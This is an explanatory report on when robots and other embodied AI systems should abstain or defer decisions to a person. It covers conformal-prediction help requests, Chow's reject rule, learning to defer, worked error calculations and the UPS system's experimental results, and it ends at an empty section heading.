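# When Robots Should Ask a Person for Help: Abstention and Deferral under Uncertainty

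## What it means for a robot to ask for help

Researchers use the term "embodied systems" for robots, driverless cars and other AI systems that sense and act in the physical world. These systems sometimes face a decision that they are likely to get wrong. One way to limit the damage is to design them to stop and pass the decision, or control of their movements, to a person. Researchers call this deferral. Most controlled experiments on deferral have taken place in simulation or in small laboratory trials, while most experience from daily use comes from driverless taxis, so a finding from one setting may not hold in another.

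*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example in which a person asks a kitchen robot to microwave "the bowl" when both a metal bowl and a plastic one are within reach. The instruction doesn't make clear which bowl the person means, and if the robot wrongly picks the metal one, it could wreck the microwave or even start a fire. If the robot asks, the person only has to give a short reply. With a single bowl, the same question would just be a nuisance, and the hard part is building a robot that asks only in the first case. How much nuisance is acceptable depends on the job. Princeton Engineering, where part of the team worked, gives the example of a surgical robot, for which a user would set a much lower tolerance for error than for a robot that cleans a living room.

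### One cycle of acting and asking

At each step, the kitchen robot's software describes the scene in text, for instance using an object detector, and adds the person's instruction. A language model (a network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word) then writes four possible next steps, including "put plastic bowl in microwave" and "put metal bowl in microwave". The software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". As a confidence check, the language model scores all five, and the software keeps every option whose score reaches a threshold. Engineers set this threshold beforehand using a statistical method called conformal prediction. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out; otherwise, it asks for help.

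The robot asks the person to pick the right option from those that remain. If the person picks "not listed here", they supply the missing step. If the right option has been eliminated, the person halts the robot. Otherwise, a separate control module turns the chosen step into movement, and the robot senses the changed scene and starts the loop again.

Tech Briefs, an engineering magazine, describes a second example in which a person mentions an apple and a dirty sponge, adds "It is rotten", and tells the robot to dispose of it. Grammatically, "it" could be either object, but the robot does not ask which one, because putting the apple in the compost scores well above every other option. The check prompts a question only when the scores fail to separate the options, and an ambiguous sentence does not always have that effect. The check is therefore only as useful as the scores. If the language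 model gives the metal bowl a very high score and the plastic bowl a very low one, the robot will put the metal bowl in the microwave without asking.

CoBot, a wheeled robot at Carnegie Mellon University, ran a version of this loop without a language model in office corridors more than a decade earlier. In *An Effective Personal Mobile Robot Agent Through Symbiotic Human-Robot Interaction* (Rosenthal, Biswas and Veloso, 2010), it accompanied visitors to their meetings. CoBot tracks its position as a set of guesses. Before each leg of the route, its software computes how widely the guesses spread and what share of them lead to the same next move. If the guesses spread too far, or if some lead to a left turn and others to driving straight on, CoBot can ask the visitor where it is. The software then replaces its estimate with the visitor's answer, and the robot drives on. The team compared several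 rules for combining the two numbers. CoBot has no arms, so its chance of opening a door is zero and it asks for help every time.

Calling either machine "unsure" means that a number it computed is on the wrong side of a threshold, and "asking" is what its program does in that case. Neither requires anything like human doubt.

### Planners, policies and vision-language-action models

Where the check sits depends on how engineers have divided the work among the robot's components. A planner chooses the next step of a task and expresses it in words or symbols, such as "put the plastic bowl in the microwave". A policy is the rule, usually a trained neural network, that turns what the robot senses into its next action. The kitchen robot uses a language model as its planner, and other software controls its movement.

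A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs motor commands, usually as a "chunk" of several future actions at once. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues, 2025) excludes models that only choose from a set of ready-made skills, because they don't generate the commands themselves. Under this definition, a language-model planner is not a VLA.

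Real systems mix the types. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a review of 89 works up to October 2026, describes a family of hierarchical VLAs in which one model writes an intermediate goal, often a subtask in plain words, and a second model turns it into movement. The review also mentions two general-purpose Google models from autumn 2026, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which control robot arms by planning the task and then writing and running control code. Google has not published details of the method.

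A planner's options are already sentences, so software can easily turn them into a question. A person can't sensibly answer a question about two lists of joint angles. Disagreement among possible movements is also an unreliable sign of trouble. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) explain in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* that there are several good ways to grasp a cup, so a policy whose predictions are split among them may well succeed with any of them.

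One system draws several possible motions from the robot's policy and uses a world model, a learned simulator, to predict where each one would lead. A vision-language model describes the predicted outcomes in text, then scores the descriptions against the instruction, with "none of the above" as an extra option. If more than one option remains after scoring, the robot asks a question. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take over the movement.

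Checking only the planner misses failures in execution, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. Their method assumes that the robot can carry out whatever step it chooses. A robot could ask which bowl to pick up, get the right answer, and still drop the bowl.

### How deferral differs from its neighbours

A machine abstains when it declines to act or answer, whether or not anyone else takes over. Deferral is the narrower case in which it hands over to someone else. A robot that leaves both bowls on the counter has abstained, which avoids the fire but leaves the food cold. If it asks which bowl to use, it has deferred, and it may still finish the job if the reply is right. The difference matters when comparing success rates, since a robot that only abstains can avoid every error by never moving.

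An emergency stop halts the robot when a person presses a button or a sensor reading crosses a fixed limit. The robot does not ask a question, and the stop gives it no instruction about what to do next. The person can also halt the kitchen robot when no option is right, but only as a last resort.

In what researchers call a human-gated arrangement, a person watches the robot constantly and decides when to step in. The robot doesn't need to check its own confidence, but the person can do little else. In a robot-gated arrangement, the robot decides when control passes between it and the person. Deferral in this report is robot-gated. Much of its appeal is that the person can do other work between requests, but this requires the robot to detect its own problems, which a human supervisor would otherwise do.

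Some robots ask for help only while they are learning. They ask a teacher questions, add the answers to their training data and later work alone. Rosenthal and colleagues distinguish CoBot from these robots because some limitations are permanent. A robot without arms, for example, cannot be taught to lift a cup of coffee. This distinction is less clear in later work. Yuan and colleagues use each human intervention twice, first to complete the current task and then to train a correction on top of the original policy, so that the robot can handle more such cases by itself.

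### What the person gives

In the smallest form of help, the person supplies a fact by answering an open question, such as "Where am I?", and the robot works out the rest. Choosing among options is even easier for the person, who only has to recognise the right one, but it works only if the right one is on the list. This is why the kitchen robot's list has an entry for steps the robot failed to include.

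A correction changes what the robot is already doing. Hi Robot, a hierarchical vision-language-action model described in the survey by Kadam and Parsa, accepts corrections from its user during the task. People often correct a robot without being asked, in which case the person, rather than the robot, has noticed the problem.

A person who takes full control steers the arm or vehicle directly for a while, then hands control back. This can rescue a robot whose policy has no good action, but it takes the most skill and time. For that reason, Yuan and colleagues treat answering a question in words as a small burden on the person and intervening physically as a large one. Remote assistance is a middle course for cars, in which a distant person advises a vehicle that keeps driving itself.

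People can also help by doing physical work for the robot. To ride an elevator, CoBot asks someone to press the call button and hold the doors, then to press the button for its floor and hold the doors again on arrival. Rosenthal and colleagues distinguish between help in which a person performs an action for the robot and help in which a person tells the robot something that lets it perform the action itself. The first kind is easy to overlook in work on language models, where help nearly always means information.

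### Where the idea comes from

Deferral draws on three lines of work. The first is the reject option in pattern recognition, which predates these robots. A program that reads characters may refuse to label a smudged one and leave it to a clerk, which lowers its error rate on the characters it does label. The second is work on robots that put questions to supervisors, teachers and passers-by, which *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks* (Rosenthal and Veloso, 2012) traces back at least to the 1990s. CoBot brought the practice into daily use; according to the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute, the team made one of the robots available to everyone in its building on September 23, 2011. The third is imitation learning, in which a robot learns by copying a person. In the DAgger family of methods, the robot acts with a teacher on call, and the teacher's interventions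 become new training data. Yuan and colleagues note that these methods typically either rely on the teacher to know when to step in or trigger the intervention with a signal computed from the robot's actions. Language-model planners came after all three. They gave robots a wide range of possible next steps and a ready way to phrase questions, but they also tend to be confidently wrong.

### What the physical world changes

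The character-reading program can leave a smudged letter until the clerk gets to it, and refusing to read that letter has no effect on the next one. A robot can rarely put off a decision this way, and its refusal to act usually affects the situation it faces next.

A robot's physical error may be impossible to undo, as when a bowl breaks or a microwave burns. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that handle objects over many steps, counts it as a safety failure when a robot reaches a state from which it can no longer complete the task, even if nobody gets hurt. The survey also stresses that errors can stay hidden. A robot may misread the scene at the start, look competent for several steps, and fail only when it touches the object it misread. The best time to ask for help can therefore be well before anything looks wrong, and in such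 cases a check that reacts to visible trouble will come too late.

Stopping is an action with its own consequences. A robot arm that has not yet picked anything up can usually just wait, but an arm holding a full bowl at an angle or a car in a lane of moving traffic cannot. Engineers have to design a safe stop, a state in which the machine can wait without adding danger (called a minimal risk condition in driving standards), and the machine needs enough time and space to reach it. Without a safe stop, a robot that hands over a decision may cause the accident that the handover was meant to prevent.

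The situation can also change while the robot waits, as when elevator doors close or food goes cold. Rosenthal and Veloso criticise earlier work for assuming that help is always available, or that the robot can wait for it indefinitely. Their CoBot waits at the elevator for a limited time and then drives off to find someone in an office, which gets help sooner but interrupts that person's work. Computing takes time too. Large VLAs produce new commands only a few times per second, and Kadam and Parsa describe a simple design in which the robot stops after every chunk of actions while the model computes the next one. A confidence check in a moving robot has to fit into the same short intervals.

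Finally, each action changes the situation the robot faces next. If it moves the wrong bowl, it must make its next decision about a changed counter, which may be unlike anything in its training data. The person's answers also affect what comes next. Much of the statistics of abstention assumes that cases are independent of one another and of the machine's earlier actions, and that assumption fails here. Ren and colleagues faced this problem when their robot had to take several steps in a row. To keep a guarantee on the success of the whole task, they had to set the threshold for asking on complete sequences of decisions.

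## When handing a decision to a person lowers the error rate

A robot's decisions depend on one another, but the mathematics of abstention starts with a simpler setting, in which a system either answers or declines each of several separate cases. This setting is enough to work out what a machine can gain by asking for help and what can cancel that gain.

### Coverage and selective risk

Coverage is the share of cases that a system handles itself, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases alone. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, write both as averages. Let g(x) be 1 if the system handles case x itself and 0 if it abstains, and let ℓ(x) be 1 if its answer to x is wrong and 0 if it is right. With E standing for the average over all cases,

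coverage = E[g(x)]

selective risk = E[ℓ(x) · g(x)] / coverage

A system that handles 800 of 1,000 cases and gets 30 of those 800 wrong has 80% coverage and a selective risk of 3.75%.

Moving the threshold for abstaining changes both selective risk and coverage. Plotting one against the other for every threshold gives a risk-coverage curve, named after the trade-off that *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) set out to describe. Geifman and El-Yaniv drew such curves for a network that sorts small photographs into ten categories and gets about 6.5% of them wrong. When it declined the 21% of test photographs with the lowest confidence scores, its error rate on the rest fell to 0.9%. By their figures, lowering coverage from 96% to 90% removed about 37 errors for every 100 extra photographs refused, while lowering it from 85% to 79% removed only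 about 9.

The curve depends on the confidence signal as much as on the network. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two signals at 60% coverage on ImageNet, a larger and harder collection of photographs. The error rate was 10% with the network's highest output score and above 20% with Monte Carlo dropout, which measures how much the output varies when the software switches off random parts of the network. In the image experiments of *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025), accuracy kept falling as the system deferred more images based on Monte Carlo dropout, but rose with three other signals.

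Selective risk excludes the cases the system declined, so a kitchen robot can keep it low by refusing every job that involves two bowls.

### Chow's rule

The standard rule for choosing a threshold comes from Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), and it follows from comparing two costs. Suppose an error costs 1, a right answer costs nothing, and abstaining costs d, a number between 0 and 1. Let p be the probability that the system's best option is right. If the system acts on that option, it errs with probability 1 − p, so acting costs 1 − p on average. Abstaining always costs d. Abstaining is therefore cheaper when

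1 − p > d, or equivalently p < 1 − d

If abstaining is a fifth as bad as an error (d = 0.2), the system should act only when its best option has at least an 80% chance of being right. If microwaving a metal bowl is a thousand times as bad as asking a question (d = 0.001), the robot should ask unless its best option has at least a 99.9% chance of being right.

A robot can apply the rule by checking whether the probability is above or below the threshold, without knowing its exact value. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with a d of 0.2, where probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same action. A badly scaled signal can therefore still work well, as long as it ranks the cases correctly and engineers set the threshold in the right place.

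Chow's rule also explains why the first refusals remove the most errors. As an engineer lowers d, the newly refused cases have an error probability of almost exactly d. At a d of 0.3, each 100 extra refusals remove about 30 errors. At 0.05, they remove about 5, and the system would have got the other 95 right. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) credits Chow with this result about diminishing returns. For a robot, the last few errors take the most questions per error to catch, because most of those questions are about cases it would have got right.

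Engineers often cannot quantify how bad abstaining is compared with making a wrong decision. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of a car's autopilot disengaging. Engineers can instead fix the highest selective risk they will accept and look for the greatest coverage, or fix the coverage and look for the lowest risk. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, prove that both approaches lead to the same kind of strategy as Chow's. The system compares its expected loss on the case with a threshold, and only the value of the threshold differs between the approaches.

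All this assumes that the estimated probabilities are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when they contain errors, and proposed separate thresholds for different classes of input. The same problem arises when a robot's language model assigns high probability to a wrong answer.

### Comparing the machine with the person

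Chow's rule assigns the same penalty d to every case the system passes up. But if the case goes to a person, the actual loss depends on whether that person gets it right. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) proposes an alternative called learning to defer, in which designers train and evaluate the machine as part of a system that includes the person. The paper describes a program that screens for melanoma, a skin cancer, and is very inaccurate on a type without pigment. If the program defers based only on its own confidence, it will pass those cases to a doctor. But the doctor may be even worse at spotting that type, in which case the program's uncertain answer would be better.

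Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derive the exact rule for minimising errors: defer when the person is at least as likely to be right on this case as the machine's best option. Since each request also has a price, Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, include a charge c for every deferral. If p is the machine's chance of being right and q is the person's, the system should defer when

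q − p > c

Jitkrittum and colleagues derived this for a small model that passes cases to a larger one, but the algebra is the same if a person replaces the larger model.

The two rules agree when the person is equally reliable on every case. If the person errs with probability e on every case, then q is 1 − e and the condition becomes p < 1 − (e + c). This is Chow's rule with d equal to e + c, and Madras and colleagues prove the equivalence in general form. The rules can disagree when the person's reliability varies from case to case.

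Suppose a robot is putting away groceries and can ask a remote operator who sees through its camera. The operator errs in 10% of cases on average, and each request carries a penalty of a tenth of an error, so an engineer using Chow's rule sets d to 0.2 and the robot asks whenever p is below 0.8. The robot picks up a glass jar, which its touch sensors give it a 70% chance of handling correctly. The operator sees mostly glare and has a 60% chance. Chow's rule has the robot ask, which makes the jar more likely to break. The robot then picks up a box with a handwritten label, which it has an 85% chance of reading correctly and the operator a 99% chance. This time the robot doesn't ask, even though the gain in accuracy would outweigh the penalty. With learning to defer, the robot would handle the jar itself and ask about the label.

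Even the better decision about the jar has a 30% chance of failure. Madras and colleagues' version of learning to defer assumes that either the machine or the person must eventually decide every case. But a robot can sometimes leave the jar on the counter, which may be the best choice when neither the robot nor the operator is reliable.

Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that a rule based only on the first decider's confidence works as well as one based on the difference between the two deciders' confidence, if both rules rank the cases in the same order. The first rule can fail when the second decider is a specialist who is good at some cases and poor at others. It also wastes requests on cases where both deciders would be guessing.

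The option to defer can also change what the machine should learn. Mozannar and Sontag construct an example with two groups of cases and an expert who handles the larger group perfectly. A simple model trained to do as well as possible on all cases does poorly on both groups. If engineers train the model and the deferral rule together, the model can leave the larger group to the expert and specialise in the smaller one.

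Learned deferral requires a record of the person's decisions, so that designers know how good the person is at each kind of case. Madras and colleagues found such data hard to obtain and simulated their decision-makers instead. Learned deferral can also be hard to tune. In *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, slight changes to the penalty settings led to large changes in how often the system deferred. When little is known about the helper, a plain threshold on the robot's own confidence may be safer, but its designers are then assuming that the helper is about equally good at everything.

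### The error of the pair

To find out whether asking helps, an evaluator has to count the errors of the robot and the person together:

total error = errors on cases the robot keeps + the person's errors on cases the robot passes over + harm done by waiting

The first two terms are Mozannar and Sontag's error terms, and the waiting term replaces Jitkrittum and colleagues' penalty for each deferral. To add the terms together, the evaluator has to measure the harm from waiting in errors, so that spoiling one task by stopping at a bad moment counts as one error. This harm usually varies from request to request. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) makes the related point that when experts have limited capacity, the penalty for a deferral depends on the current state of the system.

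Evaluators can easily forget to count the errors a person makes on deferred decisions. *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* (2018) notes that some common error measures in effect count every deferral as a correct answer. This may be reasonable if the deferred decision is then made very accurately, as when a doctor orders a better test. If a robot defers to a hurried remote operator, counting this way would make the robot look safer than it is.

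Suppose a robot makes 1,000 decisions and would get 100 of them wrong by itself. It asks a person about 200 of them, including 70 it would have gotten wrong. The person gets 4 of the 200 wrong, or 2%, and waiting does no harm. The robot still makes 30 errors on the 800 decisions it keeps, so the total is 34 errors, or 3.4% instead of 10%.

The uncertainty signal accounts for only part of the improvement. If the robot had picked its 200 cases at random, they would have contained about 20 of its errors. It would still have made the other 80, and the person's 4 errors would have brought the overall error rate to 8.4%. Giving a fifth of the decisions to someone more reliable therefore removes 1.6 percentage points of error, and using the signal to choose which ones removes another 5.

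| How the robot asks, over 1,000 decisions | Robot's errors on cases it keeps | Person's errors | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 100 | 0 | 10.0% |
| In 200 cases chosen at random | 80 | 4 | 8.4% |
| In 200 cases chosen by the signal | 30 | 4 | 3.4% |
| In 200 cases that include all its errors | 0 | 4 | 0.4% |

An experiment that only compares a robot that asks with one that never asks cannot separate these two effects. It also needs a random-asking control, in which the robot asks equally often but at moments unrelated to its uncertainty signal. For separate cases, researchers can calculate this control's average result without running it, as *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) does, because the result lies on a straight line between the machine's accuracy and the expert's. *Gatekeeper* (2025) adds an upper limit, the accuracy of a system that passes on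 its own mistakes before anything else. A real signal normally falls between the random line and this limit, and its distance from the random line measures its usefulness. In robotics, *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, 2026) includes a random-asking control because a robot's success rate can rise simply when an expert performs more of its actions.

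Asking a person stops lowering the error rate when they err in 35% of the decisions the robot passes over, which is the robot's own error rate on those decisions (70 out of 200). The robot's remaining errors amount to 3% of all decisions, and it passes over 20%. If the person errs in a share e of those, the total error rate is 3% + 20% × e, which reaches the robot's unaided rate of 10% when e is 35%. At that point, if the person is equally likely to err whether the robot would have been right or wrong, they correct about 46 of the 70 decisions it would have got wrong and get wrong about 46 of the 130 it would have got right.

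A person can therefore be much less accurate than the robot overall and still be worth asking, if the robot asks about the right cases. If it asks at random, the break-even error rate is only 10%. The person's error rate must be below 35% on the cases the robot sends, which may be harder than average for people too. Any harm caused by the request itself counts towards the same 35%.

### Five premises

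The 3.4% depends on five conditions, which can each be changed in the example while the rest stays the same.

1. *The uncertainty signal is high where the robot would fail.* The robot's requests covered 20% of its decisions but 70% of its errors. If the signal were no better than chance, they would cover only 20% of the errors and the total would be 8.4%.
2. *The threshold still holds in use.* Engineers set it on a calibration set, a collection of held-out cases with known outcomes. Suppose the robot's confidence scores run higher in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that it asks in only 50 cases and catches only 20 of its 100 errors. The total is then 8.1%, even if the person is as accurate as before.
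3. *Control passes without harm.* If one request in twenty does as much damage as an error, for instance because the robot stops with a full pan in its gripper, the total rises to 4.4%. If one in three does, the whole gain disappears.
4. *Enough helpers are free.* Suppose half of the requests, spread evenly, get no answer and the robot carries on by itself. It then makes 35 more errors, the person makes 2 fewer, and the total is 6.7%. If the robot waits for an answer instead, the cost appears as harm done by waiting.
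5. *The person is right.* The gain shrinks as the person's error rate on these cases rises from 2%, and at 35% nothing remains.

None of these conditions has to hold perfectly. A robot that asks at random still gains a little from a very reliable person, and a mediocre helper can still lower the error rate if the robot has an excellent signal for when to ask. The conditions also affect each other. If an engineer makes the robot ask more often to catch more of its errors, the helpers get more work, and more requests may go unanswered. Measuring only the quality of the signal is therefore not enough, because the error rate in use could still be close to that of a robot that never asks.

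### From single decisions to sequences of actions

A robot's task is usually a series of decisions, so a low error rate per step can still mean a high error rate per trial. Suppose a task has 20 steps, errors at different steps are independent, and any one of them ruins the task. At a 10% error rate per step, the robot completes 12% of its trials. At 3.4%, it completes 50%, which is much better but still poor. Requests for help accumulate in the same way. If the robot asks in 20% of steps, it makes four requests per trial on average, and at least one in 99% of trials.

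Each action changes the scene for the next, so real errors aren't independent. After knocking over a cup, the robot may be more likely to make further errors, or it may pick the cup back up. The 50% figure could therefore be too high or too low, and only complete trials can show which.

The rules above also compare the chances of being right only on the present decision, but a robot may need help because of what that decision causes later. Suppose a robot must pour water from a jug, which it can lift by the rim or the handle. Both grips lift the jug 98% of the time, but pouring with the rim grip spills water 40% of the time. If the robot's software only estimates whether the lift will succeed, the robot has no reason to ask before lifting. It asks during the pour, when the jug is already tilted and a person may be unable to take over safely.

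Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, call rules of this kind "myopic". They point out that deferring too late can cause irreversible harm, while deferring too early burdens the expert. At every step, their method compares what could happen if the expert decides now with what could happen if the machine does, allowing for later handovers in both cases. The system defers if the expert's decision is sufficiently likely to lead to a better outcome, even after subtracting a penalty for the expert's time. With the jug, the system would ask before the lift.

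To compare possible futures, the software needs a model of how the situation will develop, and that model can be wrong. Joshi and colleagues therefore use many plausible models and compute how often deferring now is the better choice. They found a better trade-off between outcomes and the frequency of deferral, but in treatment decisions, using synthetic, partly synthetic and real data. Their results support asking early when later harm is likely, but do not show how well a robot could predict that harm.

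*Learning to Partially Defer for Sequences* (2025) compares passing single steps to an expert with handing over all the remaining steps at once, in tasks such as planning a route between cities or summarising a text. A person who steers a robot arm for only one step may leave it in a position from which it can't continue. Having the person finish the task avoids that problem but takes more of their time.

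Geifman and El-Yaniv's method guarantees a chosen selective risk with high probability, but only for independent cases. For a fixed set of photographs, a stricter threshold never leads to fewer refusals, and an engineer can test every threshold on the same stored scores. Changing a robot's threshold changes when people intervene, which changes the situations the robot encounters and therefore its scores. Liu and colleagues note that a robot can ask for help at a larger share of steps when engineers make the threshold more permissive, so they run complete tasks at each candidate threshold.

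When steps depend on one another, researchers also cannot estimate the result of random asking from a straight line. Help at a random step may put the robot back on course, or the robot may undo it at the next step. In one of Liu and colleagues' simulated sets of tasks, random asking did slightly worse than no help at all. Researchers studying robots therefore have to run the random-asking control as a separate experiment.

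## Unclear instructions, missing information and missing skill

A robot can decide whether to ask for help by comparing its chance of success with a threshold, but that chance doesn't show what kind of help the robot needs. A kitchen robot told to "heat up the bowl of soup" might have a 60% chance of success because there are two bowls of soup on the counter, because the only bowl has its microwave-safe mark on the underside, where the camera can't see it, or because the robot's gripper keeps slipping off the rim.

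Suppose a person asks a robot to pick up a bowl. If the instruction is unclear, the robot should ask which bowl the person means. If a fact is missing, it can look for the fact, for instance by moving its camera, or ask someone who knows. If it lacks the skill, an answer won't help, and a person has to steer the arm or lift the bowl. The wrong kind of help wastes people's effort. If the robot asks which bowl to pick up and then drops it, it has interrupted someone and still failed. If a person steers the arm when naming the bowl would have been enough, they have done far more work than necessary.

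### What more training data would fix

Machine-learning researchers usually divide uncertainty into two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what a model has learned, and more training data would remove it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance or from details missing from the input, and it remains however much the model trains. The uncertainty about the slipping gripper is mostly epistemic, since more examples of thin rims would probably help. The uncertainty about the two bowls is aleatoric, because more recordings of other kitchens wouldn't reveal which bowl this person wants.

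The division helps an engineer decide whether to collect more data, but it is a poor guide to what the robot should do now. The choice between two bowls and the hidden mark both count as aleatoric, yet the robot should ask about the first and look at the underside for the second. Both are easy to resolve even though aleatoric uncertainty is called "irreducible", which here only means that more training data won't help. More data would eventually help with the slipping gripper, but not in time to heat the soup today. Some uncertainty, such as which of several good ways to grasp a cup, doesn't need to be resolved.

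*REALM* (Hagenow and Shah, 2025) describes a similar mixture of causes for variation in the motions that a trained policy proposes. The policy may have had too little data. The right action may have differed between training examples that looked alike to the robot, as when a polishing robot must press harder on some surfaces than on others. Or several paths may be equally good. Each of these can produce a wide spread of motions, so software needs information besides the spread to identify the cause.

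### Imagining the outcome before acting

Yuan and colleagues look for the cause in the predicted results of the robot's motions. Their system, Uncertainty-Aware Policy Steering (UPS), is the one mentioned earlier that compares predicted outcomes with the instruction. It first draws ten possible motions from the robot's policy for the current phase of a task, such as grasping a block or inserting it in a hole. Most outcomes still look the same after a single chunk of movement, so UPS predicts further ahead. The policy generates a chunk, a world model predicts the camera images that would follow, and the policy generates its next chunk from the last predicted image. This repeats until UPS has a predicted video of the whole phase for each of the ten motions.

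A vision-language model then describes how each recording ends, for example "The robot inserts the block into the back right hole". The software merges descriptions with the same meaning, so ten motions may leave only two or three options. It then adds "none of the above". Another vision-language model scores the options, and conformal prediction sets the threshold for keeping them, as with the kitchen robot.

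The robot carries out a single remaining motion and repeats the check at the next phase. If several options remain, it asks a question, the model rewrites the instruction to include the answer, and the check runs again. If only "none of the above" remains, it requests a takeover. Yuan and colleagues illustrate the scoring with a robot whose sampled motions either fail or put a block into one of the two back holes:

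| Instruction | Insertion fails | Back left hole | Back right hole | None of the above | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hole in the back left corner | 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.05 | Act |
| Hole on my dominant-hand side | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.15 | Ask a question |
| Front left hole | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.87 | Request a takeover |

The top score is highest for the front left hole, where the robot can't do the job. A check based only on whether the top score was high enough would treat that request like the one for the back left corner. UPS avoids this mistake because "none of the above" is one of the options, and because each of the others describes something this policy would do. If a planner writes its own list of steps, the list may include steps the policy wouldn't carry out.

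### The left-handed user

Suppose the person asks for the hole on their dominant-hand side and all ten sampled motions go to the hole on the right, so the only options are "right hole" and "none of the above". Yuan and colleagues found that a vision-language model asked directly for scores strongly favours the right hole, even though the user may be left-handed. The instruction is unclear and the skill may be missing, but the narrow list of options hides both problems.

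UPS deals with this by breaking the scoring into steps. The model first lists what the person might mean, then estimates how likely each meaning is, and finally scores the options separately for each meaning. The software combines the results:

score of an option = sum over meanings of (probability of the meaning × score of the option under that meaning)

Suppose the model assigns equal probability to left- and right-handed users. Under each meaning, it assigns 0.95 to the option that fits and 0.05 to the other. "Right hole" then scores 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.5, and so does "none of the above". Both options remain, so the robot asks. It can act if the user answers "right", but it requests a takeover if the user answers "left", because none of the motions match that instruction. Asking before requesting a takeover is better because most users would never need the takeover.

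The result depends on the probability the model assigns to a user being right-handed. About nine in ten people are, and if the model uses that figure, "right hole" scores 0.86 and "none of the above" scores 0.14. A threshold above 0.14 would eliminate "none of the above", and the robot would use the wrong hole for every left-handed user. By Chow's rule, this would be reasonable only if asking a question were more than 0.14 times as bad as a wrong insertion, which seems unlikely when the question takes one word to answer.

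"None of the above" can also occur when the robot has the skill but the sampled motions happen not to include it. If the policy goes left in one sample out of ten on average, a batch of ten samples will contain no left-going motion about 35% of the time (0.9^10). The robot would then ask a person to take over a task it can do, when drawing more samples might have been enough.

Yuan and colleagues use the left-handed user to explain their scoring, not as a separate experiment. Half of the ambiguous instructions in their simulated task mention the user's dominant or non-dominant hand, but they count a case as missing skill only when the instruction is clear. Their results therefore don't show how often UPS succeeds when the instruction is unclear and the robot also lacks the skill.

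### How well UPS worked

The team tested UPS on three tasks. In two of them, a real robot arm either put a cup into one of two bins, marked "clean" and "dirty", or inserted a block into one of two holes. In the third, a simulated arm placed a square nut on a peg with its handle facing left or right. For each task, they calibrated the threshold on 80 pairs of a starting scene and an instruction, with a target of 85%, and then tested the system on 40 more. Half the pairs in each set were clear and half were ambiguous. In 5 of the 20 clear test cases for the cup, none of the sampled motions would have placed it as instructed. The test instructions for the real arm came from the same lists as the calibration instructions, so these results provide little evidence of how UPS handles unfamiliar wording.

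For the cup, the best comparison is Forewarn, an earlier system that also predicts and describes outcomes but doesn't calibrate the scores or ask questions. With ambiguous instructions, Forewarn chose an action that failed in 8 of 20 trials, compared with 2 of 20 for UPS. UPS succeeded in 13 trials and correctly asked for a takeover in the other 5, while Forewarn succeeded in 10. Over all 40 trials, UPS had 3 failed actions and Forewarn had 10. That is a large difference, but a single trial changes the failure rate by 2.5 percentage points, and there was no control that asked for help at random.

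Yuan and colleagues then used people's corrections to train an addition to the policy and repeated the test. The success rate for the cup rose from 75% to 85%, but failed actions also rose, from 3 to 6 out of 40, and no trial ended in a request for a takeover. The robot had become more capable, but it also acted in cases it would previously have handed over. Success after training was lower in the other tasks, at 72.5% for the block and 67.5% in simulation, which the team attributes to the world model's difficulty in predicting precise contact. The statistical guarantee assumes that the imagined outcomes are accurate and the descriptions complete.

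The team measured human effort as the share of steps in each trial that a person controlled, averaged across trials. They compared UPS with HG-DAgger, in which a person watches and takes over at will, and EnsembleDAgger, in which the robot asks a person to take over when several copies of its policy disagree.

| Task | UPS | HG-DAgger | EnsembleDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup, real arm | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
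| Block, real arm | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| Nut, simulation | 0.058 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

A question counts as a single step of intervention, however long the person takes to read and answer it. This favours UPS, even though answering is easier than steering. If each ambiguous instruction led to one question, and answering it took as much effort as steering for a tenth of the trial, the intervention rate would rise by 0.05, to 0.11 for the cup and 0.10 for the block, because half of the instructions are ambiguous. UPS would need slightly more help than HG-DAgger on both real tasks, but still clearly less than EnsembleDAgger. But the figures for HG-DAgger leave out the time a person spends watching, which UPS mostly avoids. The advantage of UPS over using disagreement between policies therefore seems robust, while its advantage over using a human supervisor depends on what one counts as work.

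UPS can also respond to a missing fact only by asking a person. One cup instruction that the team classed as ambiguous is "can you put the cup somewhere it belongs, like a bin?" The bins were marked "clean" and "dirty", so the robot might have found the answer by looking inside the cup instead of asking.

### Questions a robot should decline

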